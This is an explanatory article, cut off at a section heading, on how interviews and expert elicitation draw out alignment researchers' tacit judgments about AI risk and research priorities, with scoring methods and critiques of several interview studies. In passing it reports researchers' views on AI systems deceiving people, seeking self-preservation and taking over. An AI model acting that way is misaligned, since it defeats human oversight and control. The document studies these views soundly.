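# Eliciting tacit judgment from alignment researchers through structured interviews

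## What tacit judgment is and why alignment researchers are asked for theirs

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of what they believe about the dangers of these systems, and about which research would reduce those dangers, is tacit judgment. A tacit judgment is an assessment that a person can make and act on without being able to state all the reasons for it. Interviews are one way to draw out these judgments. Another is expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or quantities, when data are scarce.

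A researcher might tell an interviewer that a rival group's agenda "won't scale", meaning that it works on today's models but will fail on much stronger ones, and put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 15%. When asked why the agenda won't scale, the researcher mentions one disappointing experiment and a resemblance to an idea the field dropped years ago, but can't think of anything else. Neither point would be enough to rule out the agenda, and the researcher's confidence plainly doesn't rest on those two alone. The 15% is even harder to explain. The researcher would reject 1% or 60%, but has no calculation that gives 15% rather than 10% or 25%. The researcher has still acted on both opinions, turning down a job because of the first and choosing a career because of the second.

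### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, gave the standard account of this condition. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from skills. A cyclist knows how to keep balance but cannot say how, and may hold an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the riding (focal knowing) while relying on many small muscular adjustments (subsidiary knowing), and people often cannot report the things they merely rely on. A report would also not be enough to pass the skill on. Nobody learns to ride from the rule for staying upright that Polanyi (1966) wrote out in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, which is to steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ the angle of imbalance.

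Recognition has the same structure, and it is closer to what a researcher does when reading a research agenda. Doctors and taxonomists learn to identify a disease or an insect by how it looks through years of supervised practice, which no textbook list of features replaces. Polanyi describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Fuchs already knew what the man looked like, but the photographs didn't bring out that knowledge. Polanyi thought scientists' hunches worked in much the same way, drawing on many clues that the scientists don't identify.

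A hunch can still be wrong. Polanyi described scientific intuition as an ordinary skill of guessing "with a chance of guessing right", and he counted optical illusions as failures of tacit knowing. In one illusion, people look into a skewed room and see a small boy as taller than a grown man, because they have seen thousands of normal rooms and assume this one is normal too. A researcher whose experience comes from one generation of AI systems could misread the next in the same way. Researchers also lack the feedback that teaches a cyclist to balance. A cyclist who balances badly falls within seconds, but nobody has yet had the feedback that would train a sense of how likely an AI catastrophe is. This is one reason to use the term "tacit judgment" here rather than "tacit knowledge".

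When the researcher in the example runs dry, the interviewer may have met any of three quite different things.

- **Reasons not yet voiced.** The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls this relational tacit knowledge: things people could describe if someone put in the effort. Commoncog, a blog that summarises Collins's scheme, adds that people sometimes don't know how to make such knowledge explicit and sometimes don't want to. A researcher may simply prefer not to criticise a friend's agenda on the record.
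- **Reasons hard to voice.** Polanyi's "marginal" clues belong here, the things at the edge of attention that a person could look at directly but normally doesn't. The researcher may be drawing on dozens of half-remembered training runs. Concrete cases and comparisons can bring some of them back, though a clue often looks feeble once it stands alone.
- **Reactions with no accessible reasons.** In an experiment that Polanyi cites, people received electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. They came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, yet could not correctly say which ones they were.

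The last kind is the most awkward because people still give explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes, and argued that they explain their responses by inferring plausible causes. Other psychologists thought this too pessimistic and defended verbal reports as data. But even a modest version of the finding means that a fluent answer is weak evidence that the interviewer has learned the real reasons for a judgment.

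### Why the field leans on judgment

Insurers estimate the probability of a car accident from the base rate in a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. There is also no theory to use in its place. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike larger than any they have observed because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts in a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

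People have still tried to find reference classes. Freitas Groff (2023) compared different ways of choosing and combining them, and got starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the estimate depends mostly on which reference class someone picks, and that choice is itself a judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the resulting numbers are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and should not guide public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. The concession matters because researchers choosing projects and funders choosing grants have to act on some view of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. Their objection applies more strongly to treating a number as a measurement than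 to asking for it to find out what somebody believes and where two people differ.

Alignment research depends even more on tacit judgment because the field is young. There is no agreed test for whether an alignment method will hold up on systems far more capable than today's, so researchers extrapolate, and they do so in different ways. The literature doesn't fully show how, because many of their opinions exist "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", as McLean (2024) put it in *Big Picture AI Safety* after interviewing 17 people in the field.

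### Forecasts of risk and judgments of priority

The researcher made two kinds of judgment. The "15%" is a judgment of risk, or a forecast. It gives the probability of an event, and if the event were defined and given a date, one could in principle check whether it happened. The other statement is a judgment of priority, which compares the value of one use of effort with that of another. It depends on how likely each line of work is to succeed, how much success would help, how many people already work on it, and what one more person would add.

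The approach most likely to work may not be the one where another researcher would help most. Suppose approach A has a 40% chance of working and 300 researchers, while approach B has a 10% chance and five. A forecaster would favor A, but someone deciding where to send the next graduate student might well pick B if a 301st researcher on A would change almost nothing. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to the notes to an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. That pessimistic forecast does not imply a ranking of the approaches.

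A researcher who says a method "won't scale" is making a forecast and also advising against working on it. Researchers could test the forecast by trying the method on larger models, but no experiment directly settles whether the advice is right. Judgments about priorities are generally hard to check because people can see the results of only one allocation of effort, not what the others would have produced.

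Polanyi believed that judgments of this second sort are fundamentally tacit. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that the blog post *more Meno* reproduces, he took up Plato's puzzle that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it. Polanyi argued that since scientists do find good problems, they must have some intimation of a hidden coherence that they cannot yet state. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, contends that the paradox dissolves without any appeal to tacit knowing. Even if the puzzle doesn't prove Polanyi's claim, his description could still fit how researchers talk about promising problems.

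### How much the interviewer fixes in advance

Methods for eliciting judgment differ mainly in how much the organiser decides in advance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer starts with a topic and makes up the questions along the way. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a prepared list of questions but may reorder them, rephrase them and ask follow-ups. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same words and order. Formal elicitation also fixes the quantity to be estimated, its definition, the form of the answer and often the rule for combining answers. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are examples, and both use repeated rounds of estimates.

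Christiano's public statements in November 2026 show what loosely structured questioning can elicit. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions and nobody can stop them, but he did not give a number at first. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked for his assessment, and Christiano described a "pretty severe risk" over the next 6–12 months. Patel checked that he meant takeover and asked him to estimate the risk. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

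Two short follow-up questions turned one adjective into an order of magnitude, a time span and a condition. They did not produce a precise estimate, and the answer is not directly comparable with the one in the lecture, which covered three years. Such distinctions are quickly lost. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, kept only the figure, though the article gave the original wording.

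Answers from open conversations are hard to compare because another guest would get different questions. Open interviews and fixed surveys can inform each other, though. For a survey of AI experts, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, transcribed 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted, used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety, and turned the top nine into statements that respondents rated from 1 to 5. The ratings measured how common each view was but didn't record the reasoning behind it.

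### Scoring a probability

Once a judgment takes the form of a probability, and the event happens or fails to happen, somebody can score it. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over $N$ questions, and lower is better:

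$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecaster who says 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Over many events of which 70% happen, the average is 0.21. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Saying 90% about those same events also averages 0.25 ($0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81$), so overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of knowing that the events were likely.

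A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely to happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both abilities. If seven of ten events happen, a person who said 70% for all ten is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, while a person who said 90% for the seven that happened and 10% for the other three scores 0.01.

If no catastrophe comes, the researcher's 15% gets a Brier score of 0.0225 and a colleague's 3% gets 0.0009, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which of them judged better. Their track records on other questions may not settle it either, because skill at forecasting elections or benchmark results may not carry over to an event unlike any before it. Forecasters are also hard to compare when the probabilities are very small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another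 who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of the better Brier score. The number is that large mainly because they assume the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than any panel will answer.

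### Whose judgment it is

"AI researcher" covers anyone who studies or builds AI systems, and most of these people do not work on alignment. "AI risk expert" is an even looser term that can include governance scholars, security specialists and philosophers who have never trained a model. Alignment researchers are a narrower group than either, and their answers differ. Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog, compared the 5–10% risk given by the median machine learning researcher in one survey with about 30% for the average person working in alignment. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average.

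Alignment researchers' high estimates of danger might reflect expertise or selection. They know the arguments for danger best, but many of them entered the field because those arguments had persuaded them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an echo chamber, in which a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They also see a selection effect among AI researchers, who tend to join the profession believing that AI can change the world. Asking AI researchers instead would therefore probably replace one bias with another.

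Field's survey shows the gap, but also how thin the evidence for it can be. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This is consistent with Field's view that exposure to the concepts matters, but it is equally consistent with people reading about the concepts because they were already worried.

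The survey had 111 respondents from 1,090 invitations. Only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered those questions.

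## Long-form and semi-structured interviews

An hour of conversation gives a researcher room to object to a question, answer a different one and explain what would change their mind. Four projects have held interviews like this with people who work on AI. Vael Gates spoke to 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 of the transcripts. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers and engineers how far AI might automate their own work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, put similar questions to 25 people in August and September 2025. Only McLean's sample consisted mainly of people chosen for their work on AI safety. Just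 three of Gates's 97 interviewees said they already worked on alignment.

### From the invitation to the report

The organiser first decides whom to invite. According to *Interviews*, the website of Gates's project, Gates drew 92 of the 97 at random from papers submitted to two major machine learning conferences and added the other five on recommendation. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. To avoid recruiting only like-minded friends, the interviewer asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

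The interviewer then needs a question guide. McLean's had five main questions, paraphrased here:

1. What will the first human-level AI look like, and when will it arrive?
2. Could AI bring about an existential catastrophe? What is the most likely way, and how probable is it?
3. Imagine a world where a catastrophe would have happened, but the AI safety community prevented it. What did the community do?
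4. Which research direction or other activity will reduce existential risk the most, and could it backfire?
5. What big mistakes has the AI safety community made?

The first two questions ask for forecasts, and the next two ask for judgments of priority. McLean also asked people to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others.

Field and colleagues had 14 questions, starting with what had brought the participant to their research and reaching regulation only near the end. The interviewer defined the main terms when they first came up. Owen spent the second half of each hour asking participants about two example tasks for an AI system, rewriting part of a model and fixing a bug, and how much of their work would disappear if AI could do such things. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, a related study of five researchers, centered its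 interviews on one hypothetical scenario of full automation. A shared example keeps the answers on the same subject even when the conversations digress.

The interviewer improvises within the guide. After a participant made a prediction, Field often asked what evidence would change their mind, and 22 of the 25 transcripts include discussion of milestones or evidence of that kind. One professor said that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be impressive. An industry researcher wanted to see AI systems get better at judging research ideas, including ideas from areas the systems had not been trained on.

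Software turns the recording into text, and the researchers remove names and make affiliations less specific. Owen cut fillers, repetitions and modifiers such as "very" from quotations, which makes them easier to read but removes some of the evidence of how strongly a person held a view.

The next step is thematic coding, in which a reader attaches a short label, called a code, to each transcript passage that expresses an idea, then groups related codes into themes. One of Field's participants argued that AI companies would keep their best models for their own research, because $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Field coded this idea as "limited compute", found it in ten transcripts, and placed it under the theme of reasons to expect internal use. This was inductive coding, which derives the codes from the transcripts. In deductive coding,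 the researcher writes the codes beforehand, based on the research questions.

Two people can read the same interview differently, so careful researchers have more than one person code it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Two other authors independently coded the material to refine the first author's codebook. Field developed the codes alone, with no check of agreement between coders, and used a language model to sort the transcripts into categories for the charts. In Gates's project, one assistant did most of the coding and Gates occasionally corrected it. The last step is to count how many transcripts contain each code and report the counts alongside quotations.

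### What the four projects found

Gates's results are now mostly of historical interest. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and Gates's script offered GPT-3 as an example of recent progress. Of the 97 interviewees, 73 said at some point that humanity would eventually build AI general enough to replace people in all current jobs. Of those 73, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years and 40% a date 50 to 200 years away (some gave more than one range). Most of the 97 had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. So the interviews mainly show how outsiders reacted to the case for worrying about alignment, often on first hearing it. A common objection was that ordinary AI development would solve such problems.

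McLean interviewed safety experts when GPT-4 was already available. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two rejected it. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, with six votes in favour and two against. Black-box evaluations, which test a model's outward behaviour, received four votes in favour.

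Evan Hubinger thought that only interpretability could show fairly reliably that a model wasn't deceiving people. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations could provide "up to 85% of what we need", and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs that interpretability would require. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how much time is left, which nobody would learn from votes or a ranking of research agendas alone.

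The eight participants in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) disagreed about how quickly AI would automate their work. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, two expected only modest help, and four fell in between. But all eight expected engineering to be automated before the choice of hypotheses. Owen points out that they therefore disagreed mostly about when AI will be able to do the engineering.

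One pessimist called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) cited a report by Anthropic that its engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools. Anthropic added that this probably didn't mean eight times the productivity, but the gain would have to be far less than eightfold to fall within the pessimist's bound.

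Of the 25 people in the 2025 interviews, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, which appears in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify the other risks. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubt about explosive growth, so at least 11 people expressed both views. The two views are consistent if faster AI research is dangerous even when growth is far from explosive.

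Participants from the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants suggested three reasons for the difference: people who believe in that path tend to leave academia for the companies, people inside the companies have watched sceptical predictions fail, and companies that need investors have reason to exaggerate. The paper lists participants by employer and role, which doesn't show how many of them do alignment research, so the figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't measure what alignment researchers think.

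### What a fixed questionnaire would have missed

McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called the definition dumb and proposed another. Richard Ngo pointed out that AI systems are much better at short tasks than at long ones, so by the time one could work alone for a month, it would already have published several physics papers. Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would look much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. On a questionnaire, either of them could have entered a year for "human-level AI" without revealing that he thought the concept was a poor one.

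The interviews also raised dangers that a survey only about AI takeover would have missed. Gillian Hadfield worried about AI systems that do not follow social and legal rules. If people let such systems into banking and law and then stop trusting those institutions, the economy could collapse in something like a bank run. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, and the chance of a permanent concentration of wealth and power at around 5%.

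Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees complained that the field relies too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight found the AI safety community too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had played some part in founding each of them. Four said people in the field don't think enough for themselves, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". This complaint matters for all elicitation in the field, because if several experts have absorbed the same view from the same famous person, their answers are worth less than the same number of independent judgments.

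A questionnaire could get at some of this by leaving space for comments. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a live follow-up adds. The experiment randomly assigned 2,243 American respondents to different versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. One group answered multiple-choice questions, then a fixed question about why they held their position. Other groups talked to an AI interviewer that tailored its follow-ups to their answers. Interviewed respondents gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. These were members of the public discussing familiar political topics. The gain for experts could be larger, because they have more to say, or smaller, because they have already rehearsed their reasons.

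### Counts with no denominator

When McLean writes that three respondents opposed a pause in AI development, it doesn't follow that the other 14 accepted one. One respondent was in favour, and the rest may have had opinions that never came up. McLean warns readers about this. If $k$ out of $n$ people express a view and $j$ express the opposite, the share who hold it can be anywhere between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n-j}{n}$$

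That means the share of interviewees who oppose a pause could be anywhere from 3/17 to 16/17 (18% to 94%). The count shows that at least three safety experts held this view and thought it worth raising, but it provides almost no information about how common the view is.

Gates tended to skip the question about working on alignment when a participant had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Thirteen people expressed a possible interest in alignment research, which is 24% of the 55 who answered the question and 13% of all 97 participants. Neither figure is a good estimate of interest among participants, because the people Gates skipped were the least likely to be interested, and asking everyone would have avoided this problem.

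Interviewees can also answer different questions without anybody noticing. McLean's wording changed gradually over the year of interviews, and participants understood it differently. Most took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't require anyone to die. Some then talked about AI seizing power and others about lasting damage to society. Plotting their probabilities together makes them look like estimates of a single event.

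One of McLean's charts shows how many breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) respondents thought still separate us from human-level AI. McLean asked only some of them and inferred the others' predictions from the "vibe" of the conversation. McLean was joking about the rigour of this, and a good listener may well guess right, but the chart reflects McLean's judgment of the experts as well as their judgment of AI.

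The coding rules can matter as much as the interviews. In Gates's project, 95 people responded to the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point, 55 of them called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both, which is natural for somebody thinking aloud. Gates's analysis counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58% acceptance. If a single "invalid" had counted as rejection instead, acceptance would have been at most 39%.

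In a milder case, Owen's report describes six of the eight participants as optimistic about automating AI research, but also says that six mostly expected AI to assist them without fully automating any significant task. Both statements are correct because the four people in the middle belong to both groups, so a headline could accurately use either one.

Field and colleagues' abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants (68%) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the body of the paper, 20 participants clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected AI companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The two passages may define the expectation differently, but a reader could take the share to be 68% from the abstract, or 50% (10 of 20) or 40% (10 of 25) from the body.

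Their results on transparency are harder to reconcile. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits on what AI systems may do. The abstract reports that "almost all" favoured transparency-based measures, and Field's later article reports that the interviewees "universally" agreed that government and the public need to see more. These claims don't strictly conflict, since people can favour transparency without preferring it to limits, but only the narrowest claim, that participants preferred transparency to limits, is given with a number.

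### Who agrees to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may not represent the rest. Suppose half of the 182 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. If 22% of that half accepted the invitation and only 5.5% of the others did, about 20 of the 25 interviewees would hold the view, which is what the study found. Nobody knows whether the real acceptance rates differed like that, but it is plausible, since people who think a topic is urgent have more reason to spend an hour on it.

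Recruitment probably skewed the sample in the same direction. Some participants had written papers on recursive self-improvement, and others came through connections made at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers and funded the study. The researchers did seek out critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Including them widens the range of arguments but doesn't make the proportions more trustworthy.

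Random selection didn't make Gates's sample representative either. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the invited conference authors accepted, even though the project paid participants, and thought that those who did were disproportionately sociable people with time to spare. When so few people accept, the sample depends mostly on who agrees to take part, even if the invitations are random.

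McLean could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, because nobody there was available, and nobody in the sample held similar views. Several respondents criticised MIRI. Hubinger defended its theoretical work, arguing that there were no capable models to experiment on when MIRI did much of it, but McLean had little chance to include the institute's own side.

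Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 people about the use of human participants in research on AI safety and ethics. They recruited them from the 93 people who had answered their survey, and acknowledge that the volunteers were probably already engaged with such research. Ten of the 17 had direct or related experience of it. The survey also found that technical researchers tended to value research methods involving human participants less. If that extends to interviews about their own opinions, the technical researchers who think such interviews are worthless may be the hardest to recruit.

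### When the interview changes the answer

Gates told participants about an imaginary AI chief executive instructed to maximise profit without exploiting people, and explained how difficult it is to put such wishes into mathematical form, before asking what they thought of the argument that systems like this would be dangerous. Gates was open about presenting reasons for concern, and compared the work to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how openly they talk. Gates thought it probably helped to be friendly, well informed and recognisably part of the research community. A brusque outsider using the same script might have collected different opinions.

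Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something. Those 58 aren't typical, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or irritated. If nobody else changed their mind, the share of the full sample would be 25%.

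All these figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have been polite to the interviewer. The figures also don't show that Gates persuaded people. Among respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the rest. But the transcripts also suggest that some people changed their views during the interview. Thirty people said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, and nine of them also estimated when it would. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation.

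Respondents who are reluctant to guess face a subtler pressure. McLean often had to push people to say anything concrete, and would ask for at least a plausible-sounding story of how things might go wrong. Respondents may have made up these stories on the spot. Field asked about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly surpass humans, and described it to anyone who hadn't read it. Seven questions later, Field asked how this risk compared with others. By then the participants had spent much of the hour thinking about it, which may have made it seem more pressing.

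Since none of these projects had a control group, the best evidence that interviews alter answers comes from Austin and colleagues. People who talked to the AI interviewer before choosing an answer were slightly more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay than people in the other groups, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. There was no such shift on tariffs. People who chose an answer first and then explained it to the interviewer gave more extreme answers when asked the same question again later. The order also affected the reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs talked more about domestic production if they had already chosen an answer, and more about protecting jobs if the conversation came first. Since people were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference must come from the procedure, which illustrates why Nisbett and Wilson distrusted the reasons people give.

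An interviewer could reply that it is good when people change their minds during an interview, because the later answer is better. Someone who has to answer at once uses whatever comes to mind, while an hour of questions can remind them of forgotten evidence or expose a contradiction. More than half of Gates's participants had never heard of AI alignment, so they hardly had a considered judgment for the interview to spoil.

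That is persuasive for people new to a subject, provided the interviewer presents both sides. It is less persuasive when one person supplies the arguments and the participant has no time to look for rebuttals. The experiment on immigration and tariffs also suggests that explaining a position can harden it, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Austin and colleagues conclude that neither the quick answer nor the considered one is clearly the "true" attitude. Interviewers could test this for forecasts by collecting probabilities before and after the conversation and seeing which score better once the outcomes are known. Experienced alignment researchers may change their views less. None of the three people in Gates's sample who already worked on alignment reported a lasting effect, though three people are too few to establish much.

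Interviewers also change their minds. McLean came away convinced that research that improves general understanding of AI is good on average, despite earlier worries that it would speed up AI development. Field found the case for concern about self-improving AI "harder to dismiss" after 25 interviews. Both may have been right to change their minds, but they also interpreted the transcripts, so their new views could have influenced their findings.

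### Conversations held in public

Podcasts and public debates are the least structured form of interview. The host has no sampling plan or common list of questions, and usually invites people who have something striking to say. But an expert may get two or three hours to develop an argument, and the host can press for specifics, as Patel did with Christiano. A debate, such as the one Patel hosted among AI researchers in November 2026, adds opponents who know the subject and can attack a weak step that a generalist host might miss or let pass. However, speakers also have a position to defend in front of an audience, which makes it harder to admit doubt.

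The incentives vary with the speaker's employer. One participant in the Field interviews said that an academic who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while others noted that companies need to impress investors. McLean adds that researchers who have worked at AI companies may have signed contracts that limit what they can say about their employer, in some cases for life. Public statements could therefore understate a danger or exaggerate AI's progress.

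Anonymity removes some of that pressure, and Field and colleagues offered it by default. Field has since proposed that the US government run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies, so that it learns what they expect and doesn't rely on their employers' public statements. Researchers' views and their employers' public positions do sometimes match. By August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

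Anonymity also makes predictions harder to follow up. Field and colleagues promised to delete the transcripts once the research was complete, so nobody will be able to ask a participant years later why a prediction failed. Two of Gates's participants, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates publish their interviews under their names. Readers can compare those interviews, like any podcast, with what the same person says later and with what happens.

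## Questions that bring out reasoning experts do not volunteer

Gates, McLean and the other interviewers mostly asked people what they thought and why. Almost everyone can give a reason when asked, even if they don't know the real one. Psychologists have therefore developed less direct methods, in which an expert relives one decision, talks while working, compares examples or rates a series of cases. They have used these methods with firefighters, nurses, tank platoon leaders and stockbrokers. None of the studies described below involved alignment researchers, so the examples about alignment researchers are invented.

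### Plausible reasons and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson tested how well people know what influences them. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them.

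In another experiment, women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, their accounts correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed, and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed.

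People who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their opinion of someone, and they were about as accurate as the readers on every rating. So the readers seem to have based their answers on the same general ideas as the outsiders about what makes a person likeable or clever. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and a later reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

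An interviewer can compare a researcher's explanation with an outsider's guess. Before asking a researcher why she dropped a project, the interviewer asks a colleague who knows only the project's title to guess the reason. If both say "it wouldn't scale", the explanation could still be true, but it may be the field's stock answer, and the interviewer has learned little about this decision.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) attributed the inaccurate reports in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed to the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report what they were attending to if they are asked for exactly that, and soon enough. People could answer many of the questions in those studies without remembering anything. Other questions were about something that had never been in memory, such as how a person would have reacted in different circumstances.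 Reports of specific, immediate thoughts are much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they focused on and what they planned. But people can focus on one thing while something else influences them. The passers-by may have correctly remembered thinking about the knit of the stockings, but the stockings' position could still have determined their choice.

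### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, the interviewer asks the expert to do a real task, such as reviewing a research proposal, and to say whatever comes to mind without explaining it. Ericsson and Simon argue that talking leaves the thinking largely unchanged unless people have to report things they would otherwise have ignored, as they often do when asked for reasons. The interviewer records the session and interrupts as little as possible. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, divides it into steps and codes them.

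A reviewer might read that a team will train its system on 2,000 labelled examples, mutter "labelled by whom?", search the appendix for an answer, and lower the score. In the written review, they might put only "weak methodology". The recording preserves what prompted the question, when it came up, and how it affected the score.

Experts tend to stop talking when the work gets hard, and skilled recognition may leave them nothing to report. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, add that experts say little during familiar tasks because they do them automatically. People talk more during an unfamiliar task, but they are then partly novices, so the interviewer learns less about their expertise. A reviewer who never mentions the budget may therefore still have been influenced by it.

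Ericsson and Simon describe a way to measure what a written account leaves out. In an experiment on learning concepts, people sorted items and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The writers' second sorting was closer to the strangers' than to their own first, although all the results were fairly similar. The writers had apparently known something they didn't include in the rule. The same test would work for research proposals. If a stranger who applies a researcher's written criteria can't reproduce the researcher's scores, the criteria are incomplete or the scores are inconsistent.

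### Going back over one decision

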